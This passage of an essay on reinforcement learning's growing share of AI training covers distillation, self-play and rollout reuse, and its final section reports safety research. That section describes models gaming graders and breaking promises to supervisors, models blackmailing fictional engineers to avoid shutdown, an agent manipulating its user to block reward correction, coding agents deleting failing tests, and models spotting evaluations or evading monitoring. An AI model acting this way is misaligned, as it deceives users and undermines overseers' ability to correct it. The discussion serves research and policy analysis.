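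A lab could reward the agent for an early sign of success, such as a better blood test result after one month. That would allow 12 rounds a year, but the agent might learn to improve the test result without making patients healthier. A simulated patient could respond in seconds, but researchers would need real trials to check the simulation. The world models that Silver and Sutton propose could help an agent choose which drug to test next, but they would not shorten the test.

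An agent waiting for trial results also needs very little compute, so this kind of slow experience could become a major source of new medical knowledge while barely changing RL's share of training compute.

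## Self-generated data and the line between imitation and experience

When an agent fixes the leap-year bug, the lab has a file of about 10,000 tokens containing the agent's reasoning, its commands, the computer's output and the patch. Training on that file can count as RL or as imitation, depending on how the lab uses it. Much of what models now imitate began as a rollout like this, so even someone who knew every figure in a lab's training budget would find the forecasts hard to score.

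### Four uses of one successful rollout

After the RL update, the lab can save the file and fine-tune the model to predict the file's tokens. It can also add the file to the next model's pretraining data, or use it to teach a smaller model. In the table, the original model and its successor are each assumed to have 30 billion active weights, and the smaller model 3 billion.

| Use of the file | FLOP | RL compute? | Whose experience is it? |
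|---|---|---|---|
| RL update | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | Yes | The model's own |
| Fine-tuning the same model | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | No | An earlier version's |
| Pretraining the next model | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | No | Another model's |
| Fine-tuning the smaller model | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | No | Another model's |

If the lab uses the file in all four ways, RL accounts for 39% of the compute and next-token prediction for 61%, although every token came from an attempt in an environment. If the compute for the seven other attempts in the group also counts as RL, its share rises to 84%. Capability is just as hard to attribute to one method. The smaller model learns to fix the bug purely by imitation, but without RL there might have been no successful repair to imitate.

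TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes Silver and Sutton's definition of experience. The definition clearly covers the RL update, but it doesn't specify whether one agent's interaction is still experience when a different agent learns from it.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab has used a task for RL or to produce training examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that even the companies selling environments would find it hard to say how much their customers do of each. Another said that trailing labs lean towards fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to run and adding examples to a fine-tuning mix is easy. *DeepSeek-V4* describes adding data from agents during mid-training, while filtering other machine-made text, such as mass-produced and templated web pages, out of the pretraining data. The filtering is meant to avoid model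 collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of other models.

### When fine-tuning and RL are the same calculation

The training formula doesn't always separate imitation from experience either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems with an RL method that gives each correct proof a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The method ignores problems the model solves more than half the time. With those rewards, the update is the same as fine-tuning on the correct proofs. The method also worked better in their tests than one that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group.

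This is RL because the model has just written the proofs itself and will write new ones after the update. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows why such fresh data matters. The company fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on the model's own unfiltered answers, which on average should have left it unchanged. Its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each batch of answers differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model slightly. After that, it is imitating an earlier version of itself, and the errors build up.

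### A teacher that scores every token

A small model that learns from a larger model's saved rollouts sees only the situations the larger model got into. If it makes an early mistake that its teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student do the writing:

1. The student attempts a task, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in one pass and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
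3. Each token gets the advantage log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation uses the same calculation, but the teacher is the model itself, rereading its own attempt. Averaged over the student's outputs, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

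In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem. The teacher model penalised the phrases that started the arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from everything before it. The method needs no grader and can train on unfinished attempts.

The published savings are large:

| Experiment | Alternative | On-policy distillation | Saving |
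|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3, AIME 2024 | RL: 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours | 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours | 10 times |
| Thinking Machines, from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | More fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions (extrapolated) | About 150 steps | 9 to 30 times |
| Thinking Machines, teaching a base model what RL had taught a copy of it | RL: 70 steps | Under 10 steps | 50 to 100 times |

None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. In the last experiment, RL produced the teacher, so the whole procedure took 1 to 2% more compute than RL alone. The procedure saves compute overall when one teacher trains many students, or when a lab can use a teacher that already exists.

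Thinking Machines Lab explains the gap by saying that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while a student only has to learn the strategy that the search found. The student may not need many tasks either. In one test, 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem brought a student close to its teacher's score on AIME. A shortage of tasks is therefore a much bigger constraint on the first model that learns a skill than on models that learn the skill from it.

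### How DeepSeek-V4 merges its specialists

DeepSeek-V3.2's training included an RL stage on a mixture of tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. There are even separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, which DeepSeek trained with different penalties for length. The final model minimises

Σ wᵢ × KL(final model ‖ specialist i)

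where wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. On a mathematics problem the final model learns from the mathematics specialist, and on a programming task from the programming one.

The Thinking Machines recipe scores only the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this makes the updates noisy and often unstable, so at every position it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state and recalculates them from it when needed.

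Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of published training methods, finds that most leading labs it covers have adopted some version of this method, because skills from one stage of RL tend to fade during the next. The specialists are usually the same size as the final model and come from the same base. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also has more than ten teachers, while GLM-5 uses an earlier version of itself as the teacher to recover abilities that later RL had weakened.

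Merging may not preserve everything RL taught the specialists. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used RL to train specialists from a model with eight billion weights on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of that model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on tests like the training problems. But on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the original model, which had averaged about 79%. The specialists themselves had lost 11.4 points, so the students inherited part of that loss. A stronger teacher with 32 billion weights reduced the students' loss to 3 points.

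Combining skills was harder still. Students that learned two abilities from separate teachers scored 18 to 24% below the better teacher on tasks that needed both. Using a better teacher and broader training data together eliminated the losses on harder problems. DeepSeek trains on far more varied tasks than these experiments used, so it may lose much less.

### RL during pretraining

Some researchers want to use RL on pretraining text. *LoopRPT* (2026) summarises one such method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, in which the model reasons before it predicts what comes next and receives a reward if its prediction matches the text. Any document can then serve as an RL task, with the human author's next words as the correct answer.

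This would take a lot of compute. If the model makes eight attempts at each prediction and writes 100 tokens of reasoning in each, at 8N FLOP per token, one prediction takes 6,400N FLOP. Ordinary pretraining takes 6N per token. Using the method on one token in a thousand would therefore roughly double the compute needed for pretraining. RL could then account for half the compute even though people had written all the text the model was learning to predict.

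In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how early in pretraining ordinary RL can start to work. They pretrained a one-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved versions along the way. They then trained each version in several ways, including RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, and ran each method until it stopped improving.

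After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score on school-level word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, without training on any worked solutions. On harder competition problems, RL alone did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining closed this gap. A model four times as large gained no more from RL than the small one.

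The experiment also bears on whether RL only sharpens a model. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained versions, but pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed SFT. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing that others have blamed on RL. That is plausible for their small model, but 32 attempts are too few to rule out the crossings that Yue and colleagues found, some of which appeared only after hundreds of attempts. SFT also lowered the model's scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged.

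RL was unreliable on the earliest versions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. Each RL run also branched off from pretraining, so the results don't show whether early RL helps a model learn more from later text, which would be the best reason to move RL into pretraining. Averaging RL and SFT updates at every step gave the best pass@32 of any method with one worked solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either RL or SFT alone.

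### One budget, several answers

Suppose a lab divides its training compute for a new model like this:

- 50% for pretraining on human text
- 15% for pretraining on rollouts saved from older models
- 20% for RL on specialists
- 15% for on-policy distillation from the specialists into the final model

RL accounts for 20% of the compute by the strictest count. If on-policy distillation counts as RL because the student writes its own text, the share is 35%. Including the saved rollouts as well raises it to 50%. But if only the final model's own training counts, the share is zero, because no reward changed that model's weights.

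Training on a token of text takes 6N FLOP, and on-policy distillation takes about 10N per token, including the compute the teacher uses to read it. The final model wrote 12% of the tokens it learns from, and another 20% come from older models' rollouts. Experience therefore makes up 12% of the data, or 32% if older models' rollouts count, and human text is the majority either way.

Measuring capability could give the opposite result. If the lab repeated the process without RL at any stage, including in the older models, and the score on a coding test fell from 70 to 20, RL would be responsible for 50 of the 70 points. RL would then dominate by this measure, even though the model learned mostly from human text and received no RL itself. Silver and Sutton could claim that their forecast about improvement had come true, even though experience had not dwarfed human data as they also forecast.

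### Is RL a way of making synthetic data?

Patel thinks the distinction is smaller than the forecasts imply. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he calls RL "a kind of synthetic data generation". A lab uses compute and a verifier to find good rollouts, then trains the model to predict them, much as it would predict text from the internet. This describes Bailey's method exactly. It fits GRPO less well, because GRPO also learns from failed attempts by making them less probable, and a collection of good rollouts contains no failed attempts.

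If Patel is right, the most valuable product of RL is data, which rivals can copy. He argues this is why open models stay only months behind closed ones. A competitor can train on a leading model's public outputs, but can't see the details of its architecture or training.

Silver and Sutton object to synthetic data from "any static procedure", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* A saved archive of rollouts is static in this sense, since a model learns little from the leap-year file once it always fixes such bugs. But a lab can train each new model on its predecessor's rollouts and then use RL on harder tasks to produce better rollouts. That data improves with the agent, though in steps of several months, and only while the lab can find harder tasks.

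Sutton later made a broader objection in the interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. For example, he said he wanted to know what the investors in front of him were thinking, and no program could generate data about that. One interviewer suggested that a lab could check which synthetic data lowers the model's loss. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the big labs' engineers went on vacation.

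These objections apply more to environments that people build than to reusing rollouts. A record of an agent's work for a real customer would contain the kind of information Sutton wants, unlike a record from a simulated shop. He would still see little point in saving either for the next model, because he expects developers of future robots to copy a trained agent and let it keep learning, whereas labs now spend huge sums retraining models on internet data.

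### Models that write their own tasks

Self-play on language models is an attempt to pass Javed's test. One copy of a model writes tasks, another tries to solve them, and both improve through RL. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists systems that do this without human-written tasks, such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero for reasoning and Agent0 for using tools.

In R-Zero, the solver answers each new question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the question-writer earns

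1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so the questions should stay at the edge of what the solver can do. In theory this could continue indefinitely.

In practice, training on self-generated data soon stops working. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4, levelled off, and later fell. To find out why, they trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the difference was zero, so the system was no longer producing anything new. This measure can give a useful warning, but it detects novelty rather than quality, so a round of gibberish would score very well.

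Other methods stall at about the same point. In *Tool-R0* (2026), small models learning to use tools usually peaked around the third round, though a model with three billion weights was still improving after five. Three rounds still made later training on human data more effective. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that a related method, which starts from human examples, stopped improving after the third of six rounds.

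Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, traced one cause of failure to the choice of tasks. In their experiment, a model wrote short Python programs and then tried to predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave two different results. The model was rewarded either for predicting the correct output or merely for agreeing with its other answers. Before training, it predicted the output correctly 14% of the time.

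| Filter | Reward for the solver | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | 71% |
| On | Agreement with its other answers | 67% |
| Off | Correct output | Under 1% |
| Off | Agreement with its other answers | Under 1% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for correct outputs failed too, because the task-writer filled the training set with programs whose output changed from run to run. Letting even 5% of the bad programs through the filter raised the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Even with a perfect filter, progress eventually stopped because the task-writer stopped producing novel tasks.

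This helps explain why AlphaZero did not have the same problem. The rules of Go give every finished game a valid result, so AlphaZero needed no separate filter.

Bailey and colleagues kept self-play going for much longer. Their system tries to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the solver hasn't proved, a task-writer proposes a simpler related one, and the proof checker scores the solver's attempts at both. When the task-writer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted statements, over 80% of which had conclusions of the form "this or that". The researchers therefore added a third copy of the model as a guide to score each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity.

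With the guide, the solver was still improving after 200 rounds. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the highest score that RL without self-play was predicted to ever reach, and its own predicted maximum was 7% higher. The seven-billion-weight solver also proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion weights, but the comparison favors the smaller model, which had eight attempts at each theorem in every round, while the larger one had four attempts at each.

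The system still depended on people, who chose the theorems it was trying to prove and so gave the task-writer a direction. They also wrote the guide's instructions by reading the proposed theorems during a long trial run and adding a rule whenever they noticed a new flaw. Once started, the final run could have continued unattended, but someone would have had to choose the next set of theorems.

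## What a larger RL share would mean for AI safety

Pretraining teaches a model to write as people do, and the model also picks up some of their habits of judgement. If a base model continues a story about an accountant who discovers a fraud, the accountant will probably worry about it, because most authors would write it that way. RL reinforces whatever came before a reward, which could be honest work, a lucky guess or a trick that the grader missed. More RL on the same base model might therefore weaken human-like dispositions that don't help to earn rewards.

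This is only a hypothesis. A model can also pick up bad dispositions from human writing, which contains a lot of deceit and revenge, and RL can reward honesty if the grader can recognise it.

### How unrewarded habits spread

A habit can spread during RL even if no grader looks at it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For one small RL update, it comes to roughly

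change in the trait's frequency ∝ covariance(trait, reward)

Two of the eight attempts at the leap-year bug pass. If the model speculates about what the tests check in three attempts, including both that pass, the covariance between speculating and passing is 2/8 − (3/8 × 2/8), or about 0.16. Because the covariance is positive, the update makes such speculation more common, even if it had nothing to do with fixing the bug. If the model speculates in all eight attempts or in none, the covariance is zero and the update doesn't change how often it speculates.

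The researchers simulated a simple learner trained with GRPO. Each action's reward depended on a hidden quality, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but did not itself affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Its frequency couldn't change if no available action showed the trait.

On this account, pretraining supplies the habits and RL selects among them. A model's preference for British spelling should survive a lot of RL because it doesn't affect reward, but its willingness to admit that a repair failed might not survive if graders give more credit to confident reports. What graders reward therefore matters more than RL's share of compute, although a weak correlation between a habit and reward has a larger effect over more updates.

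Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Mechanize and others want thousands of environments so that skills will generalise, but the same variety could also generalise reward-seeking, the habit of working out what a grader will reward. If a lab makes 10,000 updates in one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If it spreads them evenly over 100 environments, only 100 updates can reinforce that trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking. Variety should also favour doing what the user intended, since that works in most environments too. The two strategies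 earn different rewards only where a grader is wrong, and there reward-seeking earns more.

### Siding with the grader

A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what helps the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, about 20 million tokens per copy. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies measures how far the model follows the grader.

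The team applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

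The late checkpoint had broken the promise nearly as often before it saw any documents, so the striking result is the 9%. That figure suggests that the checkpoint's honesty had come to depend on what seemed likely to earn a reward.

A second set of tests used coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more impressionable. The method also correctly identified the preferences of three models that the team had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

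This is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run, and the trend varied between evaluations. Pretraining had already finished, so RL's share of compute rose along with the total amount of RL, and the model probably also became more capable and better at recognising its situation. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same RL would have had a smaller effect on a model with more pretraining.

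Cheating during training may make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers doubt that more varied training would remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward loses no reward. They worry most about what such a model would do where no grader is present.

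A finding in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* complicates that worry. In a study of models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about how someone is evaluating them, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, and thinks a model's beliefs about what a test measures may partly explain the gap.

### Values taught through text

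Alignment training based on imitation can affect behaviour well beyond its examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up experiments in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. It found that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment.

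Other training generalized better. In one dataset, the model advises users who face an ethical dilemma but never faces one itself. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of this advice helped as much as 85 million tokens imitating the test. It also reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%. Another approach combined stories about admirable AIs with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. This reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even though the material was unrelated to the test scenario.

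Dispositions that a model learns from text may also shape what it learns in later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. However, fine-tuning may change a model less than a long RL run on coding tasks would.

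It is also hard to tell why such documents work. Stories about admirable AIs might give a model better values, or they might teach it that its graders reward admirable behaviour, and either change would lower the blackmail rate. Højmark's team also used documents, and cut the late o3 checkpoint's rate of broken promises from 87% to 9% by changing what it expected the grader to reward.

Kaplan has published figures that bear more directly on pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This fits the idea that more pretraining protects good dispositions. But Kaplan warns that models have also become more aware of being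 evaluated, and the scores don't separate the effects of pretraining and later training.

None of these studies measures the effect of RL's share of training. A lab could measure it by adapting Shen and colleagues' chess experiment. It would pretrain several models on different amounts of text, give each of them several amounts of RL, and then measure reward-seeking instead of puzzle scores. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment throughout its RL runs, so part of the work would be routine.

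### Can an agent's rewards be corrected in time?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the era they forecast would bring new risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own for months gives people fewer chances to intervene. It may also be harder to understand if it stops reasoning in human language.

They also see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, and it can notice when its behaviour worries or upsets people and stop. Developers can also correct a bad reward gradually, using the user feedback described earlier. In their example, if an agent that makes paperclips caused signs of human concern, its reward would be changed long before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which might slow AI self-improvement.

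The last benefit is the weakest, because much AI research happens entirely on computers and doesn't have to wait for physical experiments such as drug trials. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will consist of RL agents, which he expects to resemble DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero more than today's language models. But he argues that no one knows, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about them.

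He mainly criticizes what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, in which developers run an agent, see it misbehave, change the reward and try again. The loop works as long as the agent can't anticipate or prevent the correction, but he argues that it will eventually fail catastrophically. In the fitness example, the agent sent late-night reminders until its user complained of tiredness. A more capable agent might predict that a complaint would change its reward, and persuade the user that tiredness is a sign of progress. Silver and Sutton's scheme would then record the user as satisfied and leave the reward unchanged.

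In a later post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that literal-minded failures of this kind will become common again because developers write RL rewards in code instead of natural language. A language model can infer from its training text that someone who asks for help getting fit doesn't want to be exhausted, but a reward formula based on step counts doesn't account for this. Byrnes overstates the contrast for current RL, in which language models often grade the work against written rubrics. But those graders can fail too, as Karpathy's string of nonsense showed.

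Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. He points out that the parts of the brain's reward system that matter here are probably not very complicated, and that people at least sometimes end up with good values.

A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of his 2025 post raised the more hopeful possibility that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. This seems right for failures that customers notice. A coding agent that deletes failing tests is a bad product, so its developer has a strong reason to fix it. But the commercial incentive is much weaker when the work looks good to both the grader and the customer, which is also when a reward-seeking model would be hardest to detect.

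Byrnes's argument applies most directly to the superlearner that Silver's company plans to build without pretraining. It applies less clearly if a lab raises RL from 20% to 60% of its compute, because the lab's model would still start with pretraining on human text. Højmark's results are more relevant to that case, and they show that starting from human text doesn't prevent reward-seeking.

### A limit on pretraining could mean more RL

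Governments or labs could also change RL's share by limiting pretraining. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average pretraining loss.

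Pachocki had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but can't say what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to reading the models' written reasoning.

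Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says perplexity leaves out at least half the picture because it misses advances made outside pretraining. He points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On that evidence, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

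Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't depend on RL. The Chinese report gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
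| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining might push them towards more RL. Flawed rewards could then teach agents to pursue high scores rather than the intended goals.

The shift could be large. Suppose a lab at the limit uses 80 units of compute for pretraining and 20 for RL, and a year later has 400 units. If it puts all the extra compute into RL, RL's share rises from 20% to 80%. The real shift would probably be smaller, because the lab might use some of the extra compute to pretrain a smaller model that reaches the same loss and takes less compute to run.

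Whether a larger RL share would make AI less safe depends on whether RL or pretraining creates worse problems. Pachocki expects models with lower loss to be harder to audit and better at detecting tests. Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Limiting pretraining might therefore keep a model's reasoning easier to read while extra RL made the model more likely to produce whatever its grader rewards, but nobody has measured this trade-off.

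Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the labs. He would also have labs wait before using a new model to develop its successor. A limit based on a model's capability after training would give labs no reason to replace pretraining with RL, because o3 would have reached it before GPT-4.5 did.
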